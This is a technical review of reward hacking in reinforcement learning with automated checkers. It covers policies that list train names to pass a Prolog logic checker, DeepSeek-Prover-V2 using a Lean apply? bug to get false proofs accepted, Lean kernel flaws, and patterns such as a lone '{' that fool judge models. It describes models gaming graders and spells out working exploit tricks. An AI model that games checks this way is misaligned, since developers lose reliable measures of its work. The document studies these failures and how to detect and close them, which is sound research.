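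Unlike most natural gaps, planted words also work on every problem. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested whether this matters by training a tiny transformer on 64 single-digit multiplications. Their checker accepted exactly one wrong answer for each problem, which kept its error rate constant, and they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. With GRPO in groups of eight, the share of rewarded responses that were wrong fell by about 10 percentage points when each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, and rose by about 66 points when all 64 problems had the same one.

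The reason is that a policy uses the same weights for every problem. When the checker accepts a wrong answer on one problem and rejects it on 63 others, most of the updates push against that answer. The same would presumably apply to a gap such as the comma error that turns "1,2" into 12, which is rewarded only when the reference matches. The updates don't push against a keyword in this way. However, the model in this experiment is very small, and the researchers had taught it the wrong answers beforehand. The learning rate also changed some of the results.

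Li and colleagues also compared two patches that removed equal numbers of false positives. One removed a wrong answer that the checker accepted on every problem, and the other removed wrong answers that it accepted on one problem each. The first patch left the policy 38 points more accurate than the second at one learning rate, and 8 points more accurate at a lower rate. The training reward stayed at 0.973 or higher with both patches, so a developer watching only the reward could not have told them apart.

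Natural false positives that are specific to each problem seem fairly harmless, at least in programming. In Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of weak unit tests, false positives never grew. Zhang suggests this may be because the untrained models were already producing the same wrong outputs. On inspection, about half of the rewarded false positives were programs with real bugs. Zhang explicitly contrasts these errors, which came with a test suite that people use, with the ones Egashira and colleagues injected.

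A low starting rate still does not guarantee safety. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs on programming tasks with built-in loopholes. Some policies that rarely used a loophole at the start came to rely on it sooner than others that had used it more, and runs with identical settings came to rely on it at different times.

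## A logic checker exploited partway through training

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, trained a policy on logic puzzles about trains, using a rule-based checker with a gap that nobody had designed. Experiments with planted loopholes can't show whether a policy would find such a gap. The training reward and the true reward moved together for about 250 steps, then separated sharply. The policy therefore exploited a rule-based checker late in training, though the checker graded logic, not mathematics.

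### Finding a rule for the trains

The puzzles come from SLR-Bench, a set of about 19,000 generated tasks that Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SLR*. Each task describes some trains, half eastbound and half westbound, and lists properties of their cars, such as colour and length. The policy has to find a rule that separates the two groups and write it in Prolog, a logic programming language. The easiest tasks have one train of each kind, while the hardest have 16 of each and a hidden rule with five conditions.

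Suppose train0 is eastbound and has one red car, car0, and train1 is westbound and has one blue car, car1. The table shows three possible answers. In Prolog, ":-" means "if", and a capital letter stands for any object.

| Answer | Meaning | Label-only checker | Same answer after renaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).` | A train with a red car is eastbound | Accepts | Accepts |
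| `eastbound(train0).` | train0 is eastbound | Accepts | Rejects |
| `eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,car0).` | A train that contains car0 is eastbound | Accepts | Rejects |

The label-only checker runs the answer in Prolog and tests whether it classifies every eastbound train as eastbound and no westbound train as eastbound. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020), an introduction to the study of how programs learn such rules, calls these two properties completeness and consistency. The checker doesn't compare the answer with the hidden rule, because people can write the same rule in many ways and a text comparison would reject correct answers, as it does in mathematics.

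Prolog treats anything it can't prove as false, so a policy can pass both tests by listing the eastbound trains by name. Every train missing from the list counts as not eastbound. The list captures no pattern, so it is useless for classifying a new train.

The prompt also specifies the form `eastbound(Train) :- Body` and includes an instruction to aim for the shortest correct rule, but the label-only checker enforces neither. Researchers already knew that memorised examples could pass. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) points out that such an answer is trivial to construct and gives this as a reason to prefer small programs. A length limit would need care, because the prompt measures length by the number of conditions in the rule's body, and a list of bare facts has none.

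The gap seems to have been unintentional at first. *SLR* describes the label test as standard practice and calls its judge "perfect". But by the time of the 2026 experiment, the researchers knew about the gap and left it open in one run to study it.

The exploit may not have distorted the benchmark's published scores. *SLR* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 nano solved 2% of the hardest tasks, while Helff and colleagues later found that it had listed names in 184 of 250 tasks. The two papers give the same cost and almost the same token count for this model, so they probably describe the same answers. A label-only checker would have accepted more than 70% of those answers, so a stricter program presumably produced the 2% score.

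### Two runs that differed only in the checker

Helff and colleagues started both runs from Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model at the stage just before its developers apply RLVR. They trained each copy on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps, which took about 48 hours on 64 H100 GPUs. One copy received its reward from the label-only checker and the other from a checker that renames the trains and cars before testing the answer. They recorded both checkers' scores in both runs, so the renaming checker's score served as the measure of true reward in the label-only run.

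Training used the version of GRPO from *Olmo 3* (2025), which doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation. In a group of eight responses, ordinary GRPO gives a lone accepted response about 2.6 times the advantage it would give each of four accepted responses, while the Olmo version gives it 1.75 times. The policy learned the exploit even with this weaker emphasis on rare successes.

In the run with the label-only checker, the training reward stayed close to the true reward until around step 250, then kept climbing while the true reward levelled off. By step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points, with a maximum reward of 10. In the run with the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

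The gap of 3.5 points suggests that the exploit had become common, but how common depends on how partial credit was awarded, which the paper doesn't explain. If only a perfect answer earned points, a list of names would score 10 before renaming and 0 afterwards, so about 35% of responses would have been lists. If points were proportional to the number of trains classified correctly, a list would still score 5 after renaming because it would get every westbound train right, so about 70% of responses would have been lists.

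*Olmo 3.1 7B Think*, a model page from AIML-TUDA, the Darmstadt laboratory behind this work, gives the recipe's default batch as 64 prompts with eight responses each. If the experiment used that default, the rewards separated after about 128,000 responses, ten times as many as with the planted tolerances but about a thirtieth of the number that preceded the lone-bracket exploit.

The policy probably didn't list trains often at the start of training. The finished Olmo 3 7B model, which its developers trained from the same checkpoint on other tasks, never listed trains in 1,000 SLR-Bench tasks.

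The comparison is strong evidence that the choice of checker caused the exploit, since nothing else differed between the runs. When the exploit began is less certain, because Helff and colleagues describe only one run per checker and read the starting point off the reward curves. Another seed might have moved it by many steps.

### What renaming catches and what it misses

The renaming check, called Isomorphic Perturbation Testing, runs after the policy has answered. The checker gives every train and car a new name throughout the task, leaves colours, lengths and other properties alone, and then runs the original answer on the renamed task. A rule about red cars still works, but a list that mentions train0 no longer proves anything because no train has that name.

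A narrower patch could have banned bare facts or the string "train0". Helff and colleagues found an answer from GPT-5 that would have passed both bans. It had the form

`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,car0_1); ... ; has_car(T,car10_1).`

where the semicolons mean "or". This looks like a general rule and uses a predicate that the prompt allows. But each car belongs to only one train, so naming the cars amounts to naming the trains. The renaming check rejects this answer too, because the cars also get new names. It closes the gap for any answer that depends on the names, including ones that nobody has thought of yet.

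The researchers read the disguised list as a sign that training may push models to conceal an exploit. A simpler explanation is that the prompt requires an answer in the form of a rule. A model that couldn't find the pattern but followed the formatting instruction would write something similar, even if it had no tendency to conceal exploits.

Even with renaming, a policy could in principle still pass by listing examples. For example, it could describe each eastbound train by its properties and join the descriptions with "or", so that a train is eastbound if it has a short red car with a railing, or a long blue car with three wheels, and so on. This list would pass because it contains no names. It takes more work to write than a list of names, and it fails whenever a description also fits a westbound train.

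The new names could also be a weakness. AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* gives the example of train0 becoming iso_t0. If the names always follow that pattern, a policy could list the new names instead. It is unlikely to guess the pattern, because the new names never appear in the prompt, and using random names would leave no pattern to guess.

The near-zero gap in the second run is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because an exploit that passed both checkers would have left no gap. The renaming check supplied the training reward, and the only other score came from the weaker label-only checker. A list of descriptions would have satisfied both. The run shows that the policy didn't learn to depend on names, but the researchers would have needed a third checker, such as one that tried each rule on new trains, to find out whether it learned some other trick.

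### Lists of names from released models

Helff and colleagues also gave 1,000 SLR-Bench tasks to released models and counted the answers that passed the label test but failed after renaming. Because these models were already trained, the counts can't show when or how they learned to give such answers. The researchers could also only presume which of OpenAI's models had gone through RLVR.

Lists were much more common on harder tasks. Across all the models in the paper, about 40 came from the ten easier levels and about 460 from the ten harder ones. GPT-5 nano produced 368 of the lists, so the totals mostly reflect one small model. But GPT-5 mini shows the same pattern. At high reasoning effort, 59 of its 83 lists were on the hardest quarter of the tasks.

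GPT-5 mini also produced more lists when it had more tokens to reason with. The paper's text reports 0, 32 and 84 lists at low, medium and high effort, although its breakdown for high effort adds up to 83. Extra effort also helped the model find real rules, raising its accuracy on the hardest tasks from 8% to 23% and then 44%. Among the hardest tasks that it failed to solve, it gave a list on none at low effort, about 9% at medium and 42% at high. This may be because a model with more time to work has more chances to notice that a list satisfies the stated conditions.

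The later leaderboard covers more models, and there the effect of effort is less regular.

| Model | Lists at low effort | Lists at medium effort | Lists at high effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 0 | 32 | 83 |
| GPT-5 nano | 70 | 368 | 325 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 4 | 57 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 5 | 4 |

All four models produced more lists at medium effort than at low, but three produced fewer at high effort than at medium. GPT-OSS 120B's count fell from 57 to 11, while its average accuracy rose from 55% to 67.5%. Perhaps it fell back on lists less often because it could solve more of the tasks.

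The leaderboard also weakens the paper's claim that lists are specific to models trained with RLVR. No conventional model in the paper produced any, which fits the claim. But many reasoning models also produced none, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.7 and the newer GPT-5.4 Mini. OpenAI's o3 Mini, by contrast, produced 140. RLVR alone evidently doesn't lead a model to list names. The tasks and checkers used in its training presumably matter, and OpenAI hasn't published those.

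A comparison between two open models is more informative. Olmo 3 32B produced no lists, while Olmo 3.1 32B, which had the same setup but longer reinforcement learning, produced 13 in 1,000 answers. Helff and colleagues take this as a sign that continued training brings out the exploit, but so few lists from a single pair of models are only weak evidence.

### Longer training, and mathematics

The controlled runs ended at about 500 steps, so they do not show whether a policy could defeat the renaming check with more training. The same laboratory, AIML-TUDA, later used the check in a much longer run. *OlmoLogic 7B Think* describes 3,350 steps on a mixture of puzzles about trains, mathematics, code and other tasks. The reward also included a bonus for short rules, and it was zero for any answer that classified half of the trains or fewer correctly. A list of names gets exactly half right after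 renaming, so it received no reward.

The resulting model scored 45.1 on SLR-Bench, against 15.1 for the standard Olmo 3 7B model and 15.7 for a control model trained for the same number of steps without the train puzzles. These scores can't show whether the policy found a new exploit, because the benchmark's standard program now also uses the renaming check, according to AIML-TUDA's *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*. An incorrect answer that earned the reward would probably pass the benchmark too.

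Results on other logic benchmarks are better evidence. The average score rose from 59.1 to 64.4, while the control stayed at 59.1, so the policy apparently learned some reasoning that carries over. It could still have used an exploit on some of the train puzzles. The model page calls the checker a "gold-standard oracle" and doesn't report a search for new exploits.

Helff and colleagues tested only this benchmark and leave open whether their findings extend to mathematics. Listing the trains takes no reasoning and works on every task, which is not true of most known gaps in Math-Verify. This is a reason to expect fewer exploits of this kind in mathematics.

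The repair doesn't transfer easily either. It works because the answer is a rule, which the checker can run again on a changed version of the task. If a problem gives the first five terms of a sequence and asks for a general formula, a checker could similarly test the formula on later terms. But most RLVR problems in mathematics ask for a single number, which can't be rerun this way, so the developer would have to change the problem and ask the policy to solve it again.

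## DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the Lean bug it learned to use

A stricter way to check mathematics is to require a complete proof in a formal language and have a program verify every step. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with the proof assistant Lean when it trained its theorem-proving model DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released in April 2025. The model still learned to write incomplete proofs that DeepSeek's check accepted. The gap in the check arose by accident, and the model probably exploited it during training. Because Lean is much harder to fool than a program that checks only final answers, the case is a good test of how much making a checker stricter can help.

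### What Lean checks

A Lean file states a theorem and then gives a proof, usually as a series of commands called tactics. The tactic `omega`, for example, can prove many statements about whole numbers. Lean runs the tactics and builds a fully detailed logical proof from their results. A small program called the kernel then checks this proof against the rules of Lean's logic. If the proof passes, Lean adds the theorem to its environment, the collection of definitions and theorems that later proofs can use.

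Tactics are numerous and complicated, and some have bugs. These bugs are normally harmless because the kernel should reject any wrong proof that a faulty tactic produces. However, as Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) explain in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, the kernel guarantees only that a proof establishes a given formal statement, not that the statement means what its author intended or that the surrounding software reports the result correctly.

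In Lean, `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. A mathematician can write it in place of a difficult step and carry on with the rest. Lean accepts the file, warns that the theorem uses `sorry`, and records that the theorem depends on `sorryAx`, an axiom that can prove anything. A training reward therefore has to exclude proofs that use `sorry`, or the policy could get credit for every theorem just by writing it.

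Most of the gaps in answer checkers can't arise in Lean. There is no final answer to extract and no numerical tolerance, and Lean rejects a flawed proof even if its conclusion is true.

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training. In the first, expert iteration, the current policy attempts problems it hasn't yet solved, and the proofs that Lean accepts become training examples for the next version. The second stage uses GRPO with the usual reward of 1 or 0, on 256 problems per iteration with 32 proofs per problem. In a group of 32, a lone accepted proof gets an advantage of about 5.5, compared with 2.47 in a group of eight. DeepSeek trained two models, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters.

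### How a missing proof passed without a warning

The tactic `apply?` searches Lean's library for results that might help with the current step and prints suggestions. People use it while writing a proof and then replace it with one of the suggestions. If none of the results completes the step, `apply?` fills the step with a `sorry`. Lean would normally print a warning about the `sorry`, and DeepSeek's check would presumably have rejected the proof.

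In Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, the warning could disappear. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, a thread on the Lean community's chat forum, reduced the model's faulty proofs to a minimal example, which another participant shortened to this:

```
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type _
  apply?
```

`False` is a statement that has no proof, so Lean should reject the file. It printed no error and no warning. Zhu worked out why:

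1. The second line refers to a type without fixing its universe level. Lean sorts types into levels, called universes, to avoid logical paradoxes, and the proof may not introduce a level that the theorem doesn't declare. The line is therefore an error.
2. `apply?` can't prove `False`, so it inserts a `sorry` and labels it "synthetic". This label is meant for placeholders that Lean inserts after it has already reported an error, but `apply?` hasn't reported one.
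3. Lean detects the universe error. Because the error message contains a synthetic `sorry`, Lean assumes that the user has already seen the underlying problem and doesn't print the message.
4. The error still stops Lean from processing the theorem any further. Lean never passes it to the kernel, never adds it to the environment and never reaches the step that prints the `sorry` warning.

As a result, Lean reports nothing, which DeepSeek's checker seems to have counted as success. One of the paper's authors, who had since left the company, said that the previous model's checker relied on Lean's warning messages and that the new one should work the same way.

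The proof never reached the kernel, so the kernel was not at fault. If a later proof refers to `f`, Lean reports that no such theorem exists. Lean's developers therefore class this as a user interface bug, not a soundness bug, which would let the kernel itself accept a false theorem.

DeepSeek's model triggered the universe error in a less obvious way. It used `Cardinal.toNat`, which turns a cardinal (the size of a possibly infinite set) into a whole number. Cardinals also have universe levels, and the model's proofs left the level open. Ammanamanchi and colleagues reprint one example from the 2005 Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The problem is to prove that if an $n \times n$ matrix has mutually orthogonal rows, entries that are all 1 or −1, and an $a \times b$ block of 1s, then $ab \le n$. The model rewrote $ab$ and $n$ as cardinals and then used `apply?` for the inequality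 it was supposed to prove. It never used the fact that the rows are orthogonal, although the claim is false without it.

### How outsiders noticed

DeepSeek had published this proof as an example of the model's skill. On PutnamBench, a set of Putnam problems written in Lean, the 7B model solved 13 problems that the 671B model had not. Ren and colleagues reported this under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning" and attributed it to a technique for handling cardinals.

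The Lean community was already discussing the model in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a thread that Jiang (2025) had started. On 1 May, a participant who had been running the 7B model pointed out that both proofs in the paper's appendix used `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing of substance. Another reported that the Kimina Lean Server, a separate proof-checking program, classed the first proof as incomplete. InfoQ (2025) reported that Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research group Epoch AI, had also raised the concern publicly.

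Several experienced Lean users needed more than a day to find the cause, even with the faulty proofs in front of them. One participant ran all of the released proofs for MiniF2F, a benchmark of mostly school-level competition problems, through Lean 4.9.0 and at first reported no issues, because that test also relied on Lean's messages. Zhu initially suspected that the long list of suggestions from `apply?` had crowded out the warning, and thought the cardinals were a coincidence, but both guesses were wrong.

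### The corrected results

Participants in Jiang's thread rechecked all 439 released MiniF2F proofs with stricter tools and found one false proof, which also used `apply?`. Together with the two Putnam proofs by the 7B model, this made three confirmed cases.

DeepSeek sent the 671B model's 49 PutnamBench proofs to the benchmark's maintainer, George Tsoukalas, who announced in June that all 49 had passed a strict check. The official score still fell to 47 out of 657, for a reason unrelated to the `apply?` bug. Two of the formal statements contained errors that made the problems much too easy.

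DeepSeek revised its paper that summer. According to participants in the thread, DeepSeek acknowledged in the new version that the 7B model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems, and said that the 671B model's outputs did not show this behaviour. DeepSeek also removed the false MiniF2F proof, which lowered one category of the validation results from 18 out of 18 to 17. The main MiniF2F score came from the test problems, where nobody found a false proof.

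The original results already contained a clue to the bug. DeepSeek tested each model in two modes, with and without reasoning before writing the proof. MiniF2F scores are for 8,192 attempts per problem, and the other scores are for 1,024.

| Model and mode | MiniF2F test | ProofNet test | PutnamBench problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, direct | 75.0% | 24.7% | 23 |
| 7B, with reasoning | 82.0% | 29.6% | 11 |
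| 671B, direct | 78.3% | 31.2% | 16 |
| 671B, with reasoning | 88.9% | 37.1% | 49 |

The 7B model in direct mode came last on MiniF2F and on ProofNet, a set of university textbook problems, but second on PutnamBench. If all 13 of its extra PutnamBench solutions were false, its score would be 10, and it would be last there too. *LeanTree* (2025), which introduces a tool for building proofs step by step, also suggests that the exploit may explain why the small model beat the large one on these problems. But the revised DeepSeek-Prover-V2 paper attributes only "several" passes to the bug, so some of the 13 may be genuine.

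### When the policy learned the exploit

It isn't known when in training the behaviour began or how much reward it earned, so the case can't count as a late exploit. It does meet the other two requirements, because the checker is known and the kernel can identify the incomplete proofs with near certainty.

Some evidence suggests that the exploit was new to this model. The author who had left DeepSeek said they had not seen the previous version, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, use `apply?` in any proof. Both versions used the same testing environment, so the bug was probably present during V1.5's training too, but that model didn't learn to exploit it.

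The false MiniF2F proof shows that the exploit probably worked during training as well as in the final tests. DeepSeek used the MiniF2F validation problems in training and collected its validation results during that process, except for two problems from a different category that the 671B model solved afterwards. A policy still in training therefore probably produced the false proof, and expert iteration trains the next policy to imitate accepted proofs.

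One participant in the thread thought the 671B model had written this proof, because the corrected table was for that model. The original paper gives at least as much reason to think a smaller model wrote it. It reports that DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, and a 7B prover together solved 90.2% of the validation problems, or 220 out of 244, the same number DeepSeek collected during training.

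Expert iteration may also explain why the exploit was most visible in direct mode. DeepSeek trained that mode mainly by expert iteration and used GRPO to improve the reasoning mode. Expert iteration retries unsolved problems until an attempt passes. If the policy can't solve a problem legitimately, the first attempt that passes is quite likely to be a false proof. Still, the 7B model went through both kinds of training, so either could have taught it the exploit.

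Rute (2025), who summarised the findings in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, had wondered in the earlier thread why the model didn't use `apply?` more often, since the tactic could apparently solve anything. One reason is that `apply?` brought no reward on its own. The model also had to cause a universe error, which it seems to have done only on a few kinds of problem. In direct mode, the 7B model failed on 61 of the 244 MiniF2F test problems after 8,192 attempts at each, or about 500,000 attempts in total. A single working use of the exploit on any of these problems would have counted as solving it.

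The model apparently wrote `Cardinal.toNat` mostly when a problem involved the sizes of finite sets or something similar. DeepSeek's training problems were mainly number theory and algebra, so the exploit probably accounted for only a small share of the total reward, which may be why DeepSeek didn't notice it. If the model had used the exploit freely, it would have solved every problem, and the jump in reward would have been obvious.

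### Checking that the theorem exists

Several standard checks would have missed the false proofs. The table combines Rute's summary with tests from the other threads.

| Check | What it tests | Result for the exploit in Lean 4.9.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building the file | Whether Lean reports an error | Passes |
| lean4checker | Whether the kernel accepts everything in the compiled file | Passes |
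| `#print axioms` | Which axioms the named theorem depends on | Fails because the theorem doesn't exist |
| SafeVerify | Whether the theorem exists, matches a reference statement and passes the kernel using only standard axioms | Fails because the theorem doesn't exist |

Rute says lean4checker is generally the gold standard. It sends compiled theorems through the kernel again, which catches most kinds of tampering, but it can't recheck a missing theorem. The easiest remedy would have been to look up the theorem by name in Lean after each proof.

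Listing the axioms does this and more. An ordinary Lean proof depends on at most three standard axioms, and any proof with a hole also depends on `sorryAx`. But while investigating the exploit, Zhu found a bug in Lean 4.19.0 that could make the command report no axioms for a theorem that used `sorry`. Lean did print an error in that case, so a careful checker has to look for errors as well as list the axioms.

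SafeVerify also compares the theorem with a reference copy of the statement, which protects against a different trick. A participant in Jiang's thread wrote a file by hand that redefined square root notation so that the root of every number was the number itself, and then "proved" that $2=\sqrt{2}$. SafeVerify rejected the proof because its statement no longer matched the reference.

Another option is to ban `apply?`, as *LeanTree* does by default. This is simple and has little downside, because a finished proof rarely needs the tactic. However, it wouldn't help against another tactic with the same flaw, while checking that the theorem exists works no matter why the theorem is missing.

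Lean 4.13.0, which came out before DeepSeek released its model, already printed the missing messages. Zhu then found a variant that still worked in the current version, and Lean's developers fixed it for version 4.20.0. DeepSeek could have avoided the original exploit by upgrading, but a team that upgraded partway through training would have had to deal with many new false negatives. When one participant ran the released MiniF2F proofs in Lean 4.19.0, 73 failed, mostly because Lean's library had renamed the theorems they used.

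Fixing Lean also does not change the trained model. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) includes a later attempt by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B at a 1997 Putnam problem. The model's proof tried two ordinary tactics, with `apply?` as a fallback if they failed. The proof passed the Kimina server's scan for the word `sorry`, but its list of axioms included `sorryAx`. Without the `apply?` line, the proof failed. This failure differed slightly from the one in 2025 because Lean had added the theorem to its environment, but the model had the same habit of using `apply?`.

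The bug also affected other researchers' comparisons. *Prover Agent* (2025), which describes a system that combines several models, took DeepSeek's scores from the revised paper and reran a competing prover, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, to make sure its baseline was reliable.

### Comparator, and the gaps it leaves

The Lean community has since released a tool called comparator for checking proofs that may be dishonest. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, it accepts only a conservative set of axioms and blocks potentially unsafe tactics. They recommend using an up-to-date version of Lean, checking the axioms, and applying the strictest available verification in any training reward. A participant in Rute's thread had already given the same advice about training, reasoning that slower checks were better than discovering an exploit after the compute had been used.

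Ammanamanchi and colleagues list the `apply?` bug among the problems that comparator doesn't address. This is a little surprising, because any tool that checks for the expected theorem should detect that it is missing, as SafeVerify did.

Comparator cannot check whether the formal statement is the right one. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five widely used Lean benchmarks and their variants, they found 4,833 possible faults and proved that 398 were real. In one CombiBench problem, an infinite word was supposed to have a smallest period $N$. The formal version assumed that no number below $N$ was a period but did not exclude zero, and every word repeats after zero steps. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, so any conclusion could be proved from them.

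DeepSeek's revised paper includes an example in which its model exploited this mistake. The proof was valid, so no improvement to the kernel would have stopped it. Most errors of this kind are specific to one problem, which makes it hard for a policy to learn to exploit them. But a policy could learn to look for contradictions in the assumptions, which would work on every problem that contained one.

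Placeholders in the training files could create another gap. Benchmark authors often write `sorry` where the proof should go, and Lean then treats the statement as proved. If the policy's code runs in the same environment, the policy could cite the statement it is supposed to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the keyword `proof_wanted`, which states a theorem without making it available to other proofs. They don't report a policy that used this gap in training.

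### The kernel bug of July 2026

In the DeepSeek case, the proof never reached the kernel. A year later, Patrick Hulin, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, discovered a soundness bug in the kernel itself. The Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.32.1, dated 22 July, say the bug could make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, and therefore of any theorem. No policy found it in training, and there is no report of one using it.

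The exploit requires a malicious metaprogram, a program inside the Lean file that runs while Lean processes the file, and it must run in the same process as the kernel. A metaprogram running there already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted, so Lean's developers say the bug created no new route of attack. The bug doesn't affect comparator, evidently because comparator runs its kernel in a separate process from the submitted code.

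This separation matters for training because provers such as DeepSeek's write whole blocks of Lean code, which could in principle include a metaprogram. A policy would be much less likely to find a working attack of this kind by chance than to find `apply?`, a tactic that people often type. But a strong model that had learned to look for bugs might not need chance, and the July discovery shows that models can already help find bugs.

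Two months later, the security company Trail of Bits found another way to derive a contradiction in Lean, again while using GPT-5.6. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that a function for cutting up text gave one result under its logical definition and another when compiled. The tactic `native_decide` accepts the results of compiled code, so a proof could combine both results to derive a contradiction. The company used this to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days. Even in the affected versions, a checker that allowed only the three standard axioms would have rejected the false proof, because `native_decide` had added a fourth to its list of axioms.

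## Why some exploits take hundreds of steps to appear

Policies exploited the planted tolerances within about 50 steps, the label-only logic checker after about 250 and the fine-tuned judge after about 450. Those runs differ in too many ways for a comparison to explain the timing. One explanation is that training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the grader accepts it, so an exploit should start sooner when both happen more often. Lyu and colleagues tested this under more controlled conditions, and their results support it. However, the results come entirely from language models acting as judges, and from a policy that the researchers had first taught to produce the patterns.

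### Exposure and the first exploit

Suppose a policy produces a pattern in a share $p$ of its responses, and the grader accepts the pattern a share $a$ of the time when it is wrong. The pattern's exposure is $p$ multiplied by $a$. With $N$ responses per training step, the pattern earns on average

$$x = N \times p \times a$$

rewards per step, and Lyu and colleagues usually state exposure in this form. If $p$ is zero, training has nothing to work on. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes the same point with a toy GRPO simulation, in which a trait can't spread if no response displays it, even when it correlates with reward.

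Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 300 steps on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, using 256 responses per step. The only reward came from one of seven judges. The judges had natural gaps, and the researchers measured how often each one accepted 14 known patterns, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Math-Verify was only a hidden monitor, so training did not reward any policy for exploiting it.

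The untrained policy produced the 14 patterns so rarely that together they would have earned less than 0.03 rewards per step. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, replacing some of them with examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers rotated these rates across three versions of the policy, so that each pattern's frequency changed while the judge's susceptibility to it stayed the same.

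The 36 main runs included three with no added patterns. Policies exploited the judge in 12 of the 36, and in all 12 the first pattern whose use rose sharply was the one with the highest exposure. Choosing the pattern with the highest acceptance rate from the judge would have identified it in six of these runs, and choosing the policy's most frequent pattern would have identified it in two. In five runs, the first exploit ranked highest on neither measure.

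These runs also help explain why Huang and colleagues' policy exploited their fine-tuned judge but not the judge it was based on. Lyu and colleagues tested both and found that the fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, while the original accepted it on 13%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs. They exploited the original in one run, the only one where any pattern's exposure to that judge was high enough.

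The added patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, far more than a developer would let in by accident. In six further runs, the researchers added only two patterns per run, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs in which one pattern was more frequent and the other was more acceptable to the judge, and they recorded their predictions before training. The table shows one run for each pair.

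| Run | Pattern | Share of responses before training | Judge's acceptance rate | Expected rewards per step | Step at which it took off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.33 | 40 |
| A | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.46 | 50 |
| B | Claim that an expert analysis confirms the answer | 2.2% | 61% | 3.37 | 50 |
| B | Claim that theorems prove the answer | 0.4% | 90% | 0.89 | 70 |
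| C | Claim that theorems prove the answer | 1.4% | 90% | 3.23 | 60 |
| C | Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.43 | Never |

In all six runs, the pattern with the higher exposure was the first to increase sharply. It was the more frequent pattern in four runs and the more acceptable one in the other two, so neither frequency nor acceptability alone would have predicted the order in every run.

### How long a rare pattern would take

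In the main runs, the first exploit had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before it took off. If the number needed is roughly constant, the wait should be inversely proportional to exposure, and the data fit this well:

$$\log t = 5.64 - 1.03 \log x$$

Here $t$ is the step at which the exploit begins. At an exposure of 3 rewards per step, the wait is about 91 steps, and doubling the exposure roughly halves the wait.

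The table shows how long a pattern would take to earn 500 rewards if the policy wrote it once in 10,000 responses and the checker always accepted it. Five hundred rewards is in the middle of the observed range.

| Responses per step | Rewards per step at the start | Steps to 500 rewards at that rate | Steps if reinforcement raises the average rate 1.2 to 2.6 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 0.0256 | About 19,500 | About 7,500 to 16,300 |
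| 8,192 | 0.82 | About 610 | About 230 to 510 |

The third column assumes the pattern never becomes more common, but each reward makes it a little more likely, so later rewards arrive faster. The last column uses the speed-up Lyu and colleagues measured, in which the first exploits earned rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times their initial exposure.

Both rows are extrapolations. Every pattern that took off first in a main run had an exposure of at least 1.92, and the pattern in the top row has an exposure 75 times lower than that. The second row also assumes that 500 rewards are enough whatever the batch size. Training usually averages over the responses in a step, so one reward among 8,192 responses may move the policy less than one among 256. Lyu and colleagues didn't vary the batch size, but Deng and colleagues varied the number of responses per problem from 16 to 64 in programming tasks with planted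 loopholes. More responses could make the exploit appear earlier, so at least the direction of the extrapolation seems right.

The formula can also be used to estimate exposure from the delay. For the lone-bracket exploit, which began at about iteration 450, it gives about 0.63 rewards per step. Huang and colleagues used 8,192 responses per iteration, and their judge accepted "{" about 63% of the time in the later tests, so the policy would have needed to write the bracket about once in 8,000 responses at the start. Lyu and colleagues found one response in 9,200 matching any of the 14 patterns in their own untrained policy. The two policies are different models of different sizes, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Still, a pattern that was present but very rare from the first step could produce a delay of 450 iterations without the policy suddenly discovering anything.

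Experiments with a rule-based reward suggest that reinforcement can shorten the wait much more, though they involved no mathematics. For *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Prime Intellect trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write stories about an ancient forest, and a program added a hidden bonus if the story contained a chosen word. The company planted this loophole, but nobody had taught the model to use the chosen words, so their starting frequencies reflect how often the model already used them.

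| Bonus word | Share of stories containing it before training | Steps until half of stories contained it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

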